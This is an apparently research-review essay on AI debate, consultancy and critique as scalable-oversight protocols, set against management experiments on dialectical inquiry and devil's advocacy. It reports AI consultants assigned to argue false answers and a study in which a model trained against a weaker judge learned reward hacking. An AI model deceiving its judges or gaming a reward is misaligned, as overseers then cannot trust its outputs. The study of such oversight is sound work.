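Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over direct answering for both human and AI judges. People gained 18 of those points from a single consultant, even though it lied half of the time, and 10 more when an opponent was added. The AI judges gained only 6 points from the consultant and 22 from the opponent. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the team that ran the 2023 experiment suggested that this difference arose because the AI judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. A judge that accepts answers from honest and dishonest consultants equally often scores 50%, so part of debate's advantage over consultancy with AI judges comes from how readily they accept a lone consultant's answer.

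### What the hidden text contributes

In these experiments, the debaters both argued and gave the judge the only available evidence about the story. To separate the effects of argument and evidence, researchers need tasks in which the judge can see everything the debaters see.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, debaters and judges had the same information. The debaters were instances of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

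When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than when answering directly, but all the judges did better still when they read the article themselves. On the text questions without a hidden article, the benefit over direct answering largely disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained from debate (p = .037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better answering directly. On the questions with images, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all the tasks, so comparing only those two methods would not have shown that the benefit over direct answering depended on the task.

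Khan and colleagues also found that their AI judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could both quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Arguments in the debaters' own words evidently helped the dishonest side more than the honest one, which fits the earlier finding that extracts helped readers and arguments did not. Khan and colleagues also warned that, without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was true, and the judge would have no way to notice.

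### Whether the replies help

If criticism is what helps a reader, as the management experiments suggest, judges should gain more from a debate with replies than from two opening statements. The AI experiments offer little support for this prediction so far. Counter-arguments did not help readers in the second experiment by Parrish and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one without a significant effect on accuracy. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became less accurate as the debate went on.

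*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) came closest to separating the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of the exchange between them. It compared debate with ordinary consultancy and with double consultancy, in which the judge has a consultant for each answer. On easier questions, judges scored 73.5% with one consultant, 82.2% with double consultancy and 82.5% with debate, so hearing both sides accounted for almost the entire gain. On harder questions the scores were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so the exchange may have contributed a little under half of the gain.

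This counts against the prediction, though not decisively. A debater who knows the rival answer can attack it in an opening statement, so even a one-round debate may contain criticism. The prediction also depended on later rounds attacking specific claims, which early AI debaters did badly. Judges rated how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments on a five-point scale, and GPT-4 averaged 1.6 while human debaters averaged 2.5. Michael and colleagues also found that in a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could refute the other. For people judging skilled debaters, replies may well matter more than the results with AI judges suggest.

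### People who already hold a view

People who supervise AI systems on real questions often start with an opinion, which may be wrong, whereas a judge who has not read a story normally starts with no opinion about it. Two recent studies recorded each judge's answer before and after the session, so the first answer serves as a direct-answering baseline.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 factual claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played every debater and consultant, using reference sources, and the judges could question it over three rounds.

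Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Final accuracy was therefore about 10 points higher with debate, a statistically significant difference. Among judges with mainstream views the difference was 15.2 points, but less than half of it came from debate improving their accuracy, which rose by 6.9 points with debate and fell by 7.5 with consultancy. Sceptical judges became more accurate under both protocols, and their 4.7-point difference in favour of debate was not statistically significant.

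Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computing. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government funded exploratory research into them and then concluded that they were not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

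The study included 507 people divided among five experiments, some of which involved group discussion or a follow-up question on a related claim. The main comparison is between 92 people who judged a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant, each of whom took part in only one session. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = .028) but did not change significantly after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

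The consultancy group happened to begin ten points ahead, so the final scores are closer than the changes suggest. With groups of this size, the gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be due to chance. A final accuracy of 57.6% is also only modestly better than guessing. The stronger evidence lies in which judges changed their minds. The published percentages make it possible to work out how often judges who began wrong became right, and how often judges who began right became wrong:

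| Study and protocol | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, debate | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, consultancy | 42% | 36% |

In both studies, consultancy corrected mistaken judges about as often as debate did. Debate did better because it talked far fewer judges out of a correct answer. A judge who starts with the right answer hears only arguments against it from a dishonest consultant, while in a debate one of the debaters also defends it.

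In both of these studies, debate moved people who were wrong more than people who were right. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, assigned consultancy moved both groups at nearly the same rate. Schwenk's 1984 experiment could not test whether debate had this selective effect.

### Weaker AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to AI models, with much less consistent results. The models in this table judged without any instructions about what to believe beforehand:

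| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Carro and colleagues point out that the models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, which left debate little room to help. That can explain a small gain, but not a loss. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same accuracy, but with debate GPT-5.2's accuracy rose and Claude Sonnet 4's fell, although the fall was just short of statistical significance. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041), so the problem was not specific to debate. Gemma-3-4B would have been more accurate without the debate.

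To create more room for improvement, the researchers instructed models to begin with either a true or a false general belief about each topic, which brought starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised accuracy to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9% for GPT-4o, both significant gains, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed on average. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate after debate when it started with a true belief and slightly less accurate when it started with a false one. Confusing instructions may explain some of this, because the researchers told models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them good reason.

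Other experiments with AI judges look more favourable to debate, mainly because they compare it with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser who is wrong half of the time. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy for every type of AI judge they tried. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, reached 70.7% accuracy after debate, 19 points more than after consultancy. This comparison does not show whether the model would have done worse without advisers.

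Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions directly than for weighing a debate. They also suggest that debate works best with a moderate gap in ability, since a very weak judge cannot follow the arguments and a judge as strong as the debaters has little to learn from them. The losses for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro in their experiment fit the second idea. Human judges fit it less well, because they still benefited from debate even though their gap in ability with the debaters may be larger than that of most of the AI judges.

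### Why the baseline matters

Debate beats direct answering if judges are more accurate with the debaters than without them. But it can beat assigned consultancy even if it makes judges less accurate, as long as it misleads them less than a consultant who argues for the wrong answer in half the sessions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that this makes consultancy a weak baseline.

Rahman and colleagues' results show how much depends on the adviser's honesty. Pooling their published figures, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the true answer and about 37% when it defended the false one. If an adviser is right in a share *c* of cases, and judges go on responding to it in the same way, their overall accuracy will be

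0.84*c* + 0.37(1 − *c*).

With *c* at 0.5, as in the experiment, this gives the observed accuracy of roughly 60%. Consultancy matches debate's 70% when *c* is about 0.7. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, consultancy would beat debate, with about 79% accuracy. The calculation is rough, since people might trust an adviser more if they knew it was free to choose its answer, but it shows that the ranking of the two protocols depends on *c*, which the experimenters fixed in advance.

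Kenton and colleagues tested this with AI judges by examining the sessions in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, was assigned the answer the model would have chosen itself. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate in this open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, they were about equally accurate in both. As the management experiments predicted, judges did slightly worse in open debate than in open consultancy when the model had chosen correctly, and much better when it had chosen incorrectly.

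Assigned consultancy is still useful for testing what happens when an adviser cannot be trusted. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case for training on human feedback, in which people cannot tell true outputs from false ones and so reward whatever sounds true. An adviser that is usually right today may not stay that way, and oversight exists for the occasions when it is wrong, so the 37% matters more here than the average. Open consultancy instead tests whether adding an opponent improves on the adviser people actually have.

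Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) pointed out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that direct answering has a weakness too. When the text is hidden, an unaided judge has less information than one who hears quotations from it, so a protocol can beat direct answering just by passing information along. Judge accuracy can also be high under a protocol that provides no oversight. In their trial on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything it said would score above 90%.

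They proposed measuring how much an AI system gains by telling the truth:

score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29, so the system does better by arguing for the true answer. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, however accurate the judge is. In a small experiment with 100 mathematics questions, debate scored best on a variant of this measure. Consultancy scored below direct answering, so its poor results are not limited to counts of correct verdicts.

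The management experiments had a similar problem with the expert approach. A critique helps more when the expert's plan is bad, and in a business case without a correct answer nobody can tell how often the expert is wrong. In the simulated shops of Cosier, Ruble and Aplin, participants given a critique did better in every market than those given the expert's plan alone, but they did not always do better than those working unaided. Comparing only the first two groups would have made the critique look useful everywhere. Schwenk's finding that devil's advocacy beats the expert approach is open to the same doubt, because it does not establish how either group would have compared with people working unaided.

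### How far the results fit the management experiments

The results with AI judges match the management experiments fairly well when the adviser can choose its own answer. Opposing plans did not reliably help readers more than a single expert's plan, and open debate did not reliably help AI judges more than open consultancy. The experiments without a hidden text also resemble the price-earnings studies, whose subjects could see the figures that the advice was about. In both, a second opinion on shared information brought little or no consistent improvement.

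People judged more accurately with AI debate than the management experiments would predict. Some of debate's lead over consultancy comes from the dishonest consultants, but that cannot explain why people were more accurate after the debate than before it. A more likely reason is that the debaters had information the judges lacked. Khan and colleagues' debaters had the story, Rahman and colleagues' had reference sources, and Carro and colleagues' could draw on an AI model's knowledge of specialist subjects. The MBA students who saw conflicting predictions, by contrast, already had the cues in front of them. On this reading, disagreement alone does little for accuracy in either field, and AI debate helps people most when it also gives them evidence. None of these three studies gave people a consultant that chose its own answer, so they don't show whether people do better with two AI advisers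 than with one that is usually right.

AI debate experiments and the prediction tasks in the management experiments both have a known correct answer, which strategic planning lacks. In a typical AI debate experiment, one of the two answers is correct and one debater always defends it. A company that compares a plan with a counterplan has no guarantee that either is right.

Suppose two plans each have an independent 60% chance of being sound. Both will be sound 36% of the time and both unsound 16% of the time, so the manager's choice matters only in the remaining 48% of cases. If the manager picks the sound plan in 84% of those cases, the accuracy that Michael and colleagues found for human debates, they will end up with a sound plan about 76% of the time. Picking at random would give 60%. Better judgement therefore adds 16 percentage points, compared with 34 in an experiment where exactly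 one answer is always correct.

When both plans are unsound, the manager needs a third, and dialectical inquiry asks participants to propose one after they have debated the first two. AI debate has no established equivalent of this step. *Empirical Progress on Debate* calls the choice between two wrong answers an underexplored problem, because it is unclear how a judge's verdict should then move the model toward the right answer.

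## One critic instead of two advocates

Readers in the management experiments gained at least as much from a critique of a plan as from a counterplan. If AI judges respond similarly, one critic should help them as much as a second debater with a rival answer. In experiments from 2026, a critic made a weak judge considerably better at spotting wrong answers, but only with some models. No known AI study has directly compared a critic with a second debater.

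### A choice or a check

A critique shows the judge where to check an answer but, unlike a rival answer, doesn't give the judge an alternative. Suppose an AI system writes programs for 100 problems and gets 60 right, and a second system writes rival programs that solve 20 of the 40 problems the first got wrong. A judge who always chose the better program would end up with 80 working programs but, if forced to choose, would also approve a faulty program for each of the 20 problems that both systems failed. If the second system wrote critiques instead, even a perfect judge would end up with only 60 working programs, but would know that the other 40 were faulty.

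The rival is therefore more useful to someone who needs a working program, while the critic is more useful when the main concern is to avoid approving a bad one. That is mostly the concern in training an AI system. Rewarding a wrong answer teaches the system to produce more like it, while withholding the reward discourages such answers even if nobody knows the right one.

A critique can also make checking easier. Elasky and colleagues describe a contest problem that asked for a tree (a branching structure) with *n* nodes. A node's size is the number of nodes below it plus itself, and the sizes had to add up to a requested total *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program refused requests only if *s* was below *n* or too large. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the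 true minimum, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the total could not be less than 5, and rejected the program.

A correct rival program would have handled that request properly, but the judge would have had to find for itself where the two programs differed. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post on the same experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal write that the critic is useful mainly because it turns a large problem into a smaller one that the judge can check.

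### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The debater played both proposer and critic. Three pairs worked on 976 programming-contest problems, where a correct program had to pass hidden tests. The other two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require the solver to infer a rule from example grids and produce a new grid exactly. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no hidden evidence to pass on. The main baseline, open consultancy, had no critic.

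The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. F1 combines two measures of one kind of verdict. For approvals, precision is the share of approved answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge approves. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for approvals and the F1 for rejections. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 54 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. For approvals, precision is 54/78 and recall is 54/60, so F1 is 0.78. For rejections, precision is 16/22 and recall is 16/40, so F1 is 0.52. The macro-F1 is 0.65. If the judge approved all 100 answers, it would be right 60% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.375 because its F1 for rejections would be zero.

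Debate raised macro-F1 substantially for three of the pairs (one point here is 0.01):

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
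| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash approved a wrong answer in 18.3% of all cases after consultancy and in 8.3% after debate. That rate fell from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 16.0% to 8.7% for Qwen3.5-35B. None of the three judges rejected more right answers after debate than after consultancy.

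The size of debate's gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to look for a failing input. With a simpler prompt, macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while debate stayed near 0.84, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. About half of the original gain came from a prompt that made the judge worse at assessing a lone adviser.

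A commenter on the blog post objected that macro-F1 can favour debate simply because judges approve fewer answers after it. The lower approval rate does not explain the result. The June 2026 revision of *When does debate help a weak judge?* responds with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair. Judges who approved answers at random, at the same rates as the real judges, would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about one point. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 percentage points for that pair and by about 11 for each of the logic pairs.

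### When the critic has something to add

Elasky and colleagues concluded that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of summarising them as testimony.

The first condition requires a critic to assess answers better than the judge it advises. Being better at assessing answers than at producing them is not enough, because that was true of all the debater models, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing. In those two pairs, the critic assessed answers about as well as a judge who saw only the proposed answer.

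The researchers also gave the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to a new judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model that had played the critic. Macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 but stayed at about 0.84 after debate, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The critic had apparently been supplying an ability that the new judge already had.

To test the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge checked anything itself before reaching a correct verdict. The judges in the three successful pairs did so in at least 88% of reviewed verdicts, both after consultancy and after debate. For gpt-oss-20B the rate fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and for Qwen3-4B from 67% to 53%. No person verified Claude Opus's labels, so the large drop for gpt-oss-20B is more trustworthy than the smaller one for Qwen3-4B.

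In one of the gpt-oss debates, the proposer's program printed 4 when its input was 0, although the right output was 1. The critic identified that input. The judge then wrote out a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program contained no such rule, but the judge approved it with a stated confidence of 0.99.

An invented example shows how the two conditions differ. Working alone, the judge from the macro-F1 calculation rejects 16 of the 40 wrong answers and 6 of the 60 right ones. A critic is then added, which flags the answers it thinks are wrong. The judge approves every answer without a flag and rejects a flagged answer if it upholds the flag.

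| Situation | Flags raised | Flags checked | Flags upheld | Correct verdicts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | – | – | 70 | 0.65 |
| Both conditions met | 38 (32 on wrong answers, 6 on right ones) | 38 | 32 (30 and 2) | 88 | 0.87 |
| Critic no better than the judge | 22 (16 and 6) | 22 | 17 (15 and 2) | 73 | 0.67 |
| Judge rarely checks | 38 (32 and 6) | 8 | 13 (12 and 1) | 71 | 0.63 |

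If the critic is no better than the judge, careful checking removes a few mistaken flags, but the critic leaves 24 wrong answers unflagged. In the last row the critic is good, but the judge checks only eight flags and upholds the seven that are sound. The judge treats the other 30 flags as one opinion against another and sides with the proposer on 24 of them, so most of the critic's knowledge goes unused.

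However, a judge who upheld all 38 flags without checking any would reach 86 correct verdicts, only two fewer than the careful judge. The revised blog post suggests that something like this happened in the experiments. The judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The researchers concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. Some of the drop may also occur because questions that defeat a good critic are probably harder for the judge too.

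This makes the second condition less secure than the first. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairs, so we can't tell from five pairs whether the second matters separately. The strongest reason to want a judge that checks the critic's flags is safety. If a dishonest critic flagged all 60 right answers and none of the wrong ones, a judge who trusted every flag would get all 100 verdicts wrong.

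The revised post also added tests on mathematics problems with three of the pairs. Debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pair and for gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code. But the judges also assessed answers without hearing any defence of them, and this changes the picture:

| Pair, on mathematics | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
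| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

For all three pairs, the proposer's defence lowered the judge's macro-F1. The gpt-oss judge did no better after debate than with the answer alone, so its gain over consultancy only reversed the harm done by the one-sided defence. Cosier, Ruble and Aplin saw a similar pattern in one of their simulated markets. Only in the larger Qwen pair did the judge do better after debate than with the answer alone.

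### What later rounds add

The proposer and critic in these experiments then exchanged rebuttals, but removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Rebuttals did move 104 of Qwen3-4B's verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, but its macro-F1 did not improve. For the Opus pair, a full debate cost about $1.55 per puzzle, roughly twice as much as a single critique.

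A critic reads the answer before speaking, so its first message is already a reply. The result therefore fits the management finding that criticism is the useful part, and it suggests that one round of criticism may be enough.

A second round can even make results worse, as *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) found when it tested AI systems that reviewed a piece of work over one or two rounds. When the reviewer could see its earlier exchange with the author, it sometimes listed errors in the author's replies instead of in the work. None of these models had been trained to debate, and Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals might still be valuable during training.

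### Using a critic to select answers

A critic might help a judge label individual answers but still fail to steer an AI system towards better ones, because a system optimized for the judge's approval will find answers whose flaws the judge misses. Gould, Martin and colleagues, working with the research group Arcadia Alignment, studied this problem in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). They imitated the effect of training by selecting among many sampled answers, without changing the model.

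For each question, they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge estimated the probability *J*(*a*, *c*) that solution *a* was correct after reading critique *c*. In the ideal version of the game, the winning solution is the one that best survives its strongest critique:

max over *a* of min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*).

The researchers approached this ideal gradually by increasing *n* in "best of *n*" selection. They drew *n* solutions at random from the pool, allowing repeats, and kept the one that the judge scored highest. With *n* = 1, the highest-scoring of the 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being selected. With *n* = 10, its chance is 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%. They selected critiques the same way, keeping the one that lowered the judge's score most.

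Without a critic, stronger selection on a set of programming problems made the chosen solutions more convincing to the judge but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed the decline in accuracy. It also helped on proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and generally improved accuracy across the models tested. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on the programming problems and on grid puzzles but reduced it on the Lean proofs. The main experiment covered only 28 questions, so these differences between tasks are tentative.

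On average, choosing the most damaging critique made almost no difference to accuracy. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques was much more useful. This suggests that a supervisor who can get ten critiques should read all ten, not just the harshest.

The prompts forbade these critics to concede that a solution was correct, which makes them closer to a traditional devil's advocate than the critics that Elasky and colleagues used, who could agree with the proposer. One example shows the danger of such a critic. A program had to calculate how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a simple network. In a weak critique, the critic found no counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic described a network with a centre and two neighbours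 and said that the true average was 4 while the program gave 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

The program was wrong, as the critique claimed, but the critique's own calculation was wrong too. The walk reaches one neighbour in one step and returns to the centre in another. It then needs three more steps on average to reach the other neighbour, because each attempt has an even chance of going the wrong way and adding two steps. The true average is 5. The judge had to answer in one word, with no room to work this out, and reached the right verdict after reading a false calculation.

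### The comparison that is still missing

These results agree with the management record that adding a critic to a single adviser often helps. They don't show whether a critic is better than a rival adviser. Debate over two answers helped most in the AI experiments that hid a text from the judge and assigned the debaters their sides. Elasky and colleagues did neither, so either difference could explain a larger gain in one set of experiments.

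Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026), in *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, had two expert models defend their own, opposing answers. On six tasks, a weaker judge did better with this format than with a single expert. This result supports using rival answers, but the tasks and judges differed from those in the critique experiments.

Elasky and colleagues came closer in a preliminary test, in which two consultants each solved the same programming problem and defended their answer without seeing the other's work. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.72, hardly better than with one consultant and well below the 0.83 it reached with a critic. For the smaller pair, adding the second consultant made the judge significantly worse. This is as discouraging as the management results for two plans without replies. However, the consultants did not have to disagree, so many of their answers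 may have been equivalent. Elasky and colleagues also abandoned a debate between two proposers early on, because debaters judged only on their own answers have no incentive to engage with each other.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) also comes close to testing one critic against two advocates. It describes training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Reward hacking, in which the model learns to raise its score without doing the task better, developed faster when the judge saw two solutions to compare than when it saw one. Training with a critic slowed reward hacking on the same kind of problems. But nobody argued for either of the two solutions, so the experiment compared a critic with an alternative solution that had no advocate.

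A direct test could use the design of Schwenk's 1982 experiment. Researchers would fix one proposed answer to each question and show it to the same judge in four ways: alone, with a critique, with a defended rival answer, and with both. The same model would write the critique and the defense of the rival, using the same length and compute for each. Each time, the judge would decide whether the original answer was correct, and could reject the rival as well.

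The results would need separate counts for three kinds of question:

- The original answer is right and the rival is wrong.
- The original answer is wrong and the rival is right.
- Both answers are wrong.

A rival should be most useful in the second case, where the judge can recognise a better answer. In the third case, a rival could mislead the judge by making the original look good in comparison, and a critique should have its clearest advantage there. An experiment that always included one correct answer would leave out the third case and so favour the rival.

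The test would also need about 630 questions to detect a difference of five percentage points in accuracy between two of the formats, if they led to different verdicts on 20% of questions. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 976 programming problems would be enough, but the 120 logic puzzles would not. Running the same material with human judges would connect the result to the management experiments, whose readers were all people.

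## Group debate compared with consensus

In the active management experiments, the decision-makers themselves argued over the plans, and researchers usually compared them with groups that sought consensus through free discussion. Structured conflict led to better decisions than consensus in most of these experiments, but not all. The closest AI evidence comes from panels of judges who discussed a debate after reading it. Discussion did not make human panels more accurate, and panels of identical AI models became less accurate when they had to agree.

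### Groups working on a business case

Several later experiments followed the design of *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making*, by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986). In that study, according to Simko, MBA students analysed a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Chanin and Simko (1991) replicated the design with a different task in *The Boundaries Extended*, using groups of four.

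In the version of dialectical inquiry that Schweiger's team ran, some members of each group received a written plan and the assumptions behind it. They wrote a counterplan that negated those assumptions, and the two sides debated. Devil's advocacy used a critique instead of a counterplan. Management teachers and researchers then rated each group's assumptions and final recommendations. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both produced better recommendations than consensus did.

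*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found the same pattern among middle managers who were advancing quickly and took part in strategic planning. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made significantly better decisions than consensus groups, with no difference between the two. Practice improved decisions under all three methods and reduced the time groups needed.

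The effect of practice matters for AI debate because experiments on it often use beginners as judges. In Carro and colleagues' main comparison, each person judged only one session, but a professional AI supervisor might judge hundreds. Single-session experiments may understate how accurate human judges could become. They could also produce the wrong ranking of protocols if practice helps more with some than with others, although there is no sign of this in the managers' results.

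### Why the conflict groups did better

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's work with what its members produced individually. Suppose four people working alone write plans that earn 3, 4, 5 and 8 points out of 10. If their group's plan earns 5, the group has done no better than it would on average by picking one of the four plans at random. The group could earn 8 by recognising and adopting its best member's plan, but it would have to improve on that plan to earn more.

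The conflict groups made significantly better recommendations than their average member, and also better ones than their best member. The consensus groups' recommendations were not significantly better than those of their average or best member. Schweiger and Sandberg concluded that structured conflict makes better use of members' individual abilities.

To beat their best member, the groups must have corrected or combined ideas, not just picked the best of their initial plans. Mason and Mitroff hoped dialectical inquiry would produce this kind of improvement. The consensus result is less informative because a small improvement could have gone undetected.

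### Groups that showed no advantage

Online groups gave a different result in *Group strategic decision making* (Fjermestad, Czech and colleagues, 1995), where members contributed at different times through a computer system. Dialectical inquiry and constructive consensus produced equally effective decisions, but dialectical inquiry took significantly longer. The dialectical inquiry groups thought they had evaluated the problem in more depth, so feeling thorough is a poor guide to whether a procedure worked.

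AI debates are usually written, so they resemble groups that communicate by computer more than groups that meet in person. Writing does not seem to remove all the benefits of conflict. Valacich and Schwenk compared the two kinds of groups and found that those using devil's advocacy considered more solutions to a case problem and chose a better recommendation than those using dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. The computer groups also considered more solutions than the groups that met in person, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. The experiment had no consensus condition, so it helps in choosing between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry but does not show whether either works better than free discussion.

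*A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies* included consensus among the methods it tested on 72 undergraduates, who worked in 12 groups of six. The three methods did not differ significantly in decision quality. But with only four groups per method, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeded two standard deviations, so the result does little to weaken the findings in favour of conflict.

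Group members' cognitive complexity, roughly how many distinctions and connections they make when thinking about a problem, may also matter. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) sorted people by this trait into 25 groups, each with members of similar complexity. Low-complexity groups that used devil's advocacy wrote worse recommendations than all the other groups, and their members participated less equally. A critique may be harder to use than a counterplan because the audience has to work out what to do instead. If so, weak AI judges might do better with two rival answers than with one answer and a critique. The little evidence available suggests otherwise, since a second consultant made the weakest judge less accurate in the preliminary test by Elasky and colleagues.

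### Groups running a simulated company

Simko thought business cases were a poor test of planning. A group can fully analyze a case in a few hours, never lives with the consequences of its decisions, and is scored according to other people's opinions. Chanin and Simko therefore used the Executive Game, a computer simulation in which teams run competing companies and set prices, marketing, production and investment each quarter.

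Sixteen groups of students played over a semester, and eight groups of managers played for a day. Groups using dialectical inquiry spent significantly more on plant and on research and development than groups using devil's advocacy, consensus or no set method. Chanin and Simko took this as a sign of better long-term planning. But a company can invest too much, so higher spending alone does not show that these groups made better decisions.

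Simko's 1992 experiment also measured performance. Of its 40 teams, 24 were made up of undergraduates and played for three simulated years. The other 16, eight of MBA students and eight of managers, played for one. Some teams used a new method called dialectical exchange, in which two subgroups write plans independently, swap them, and argue for each other's plan. Dialectical exchange and ordinary dialectical inquiry both outperformed consensus, with little difference between them.

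This study is a useful addition to the case experiments because profits are harder to dispute than raters' opinions. However, only two teams of managers and two of MBA students used each method, so most of the evidence comes from undergraduates. The teams also competed with one another, and when one company takes customers from another, the winner's gain and the loser's loss both widen the gap between their methods. The gap might have been smaller if each team had faced the same fixed market.

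### What consensus could mean in AI oversight

A supervisor could seek agreement among the judges, among the AI systems that advise them, or among AI systems that do a job together. Each arrangement resembles the management procedure in a different way.

A panel of judges is the most literal match, but its members have already read a debate. Experiments on panels therefore test what discussion adds to structured conflict rather than how the two compare.

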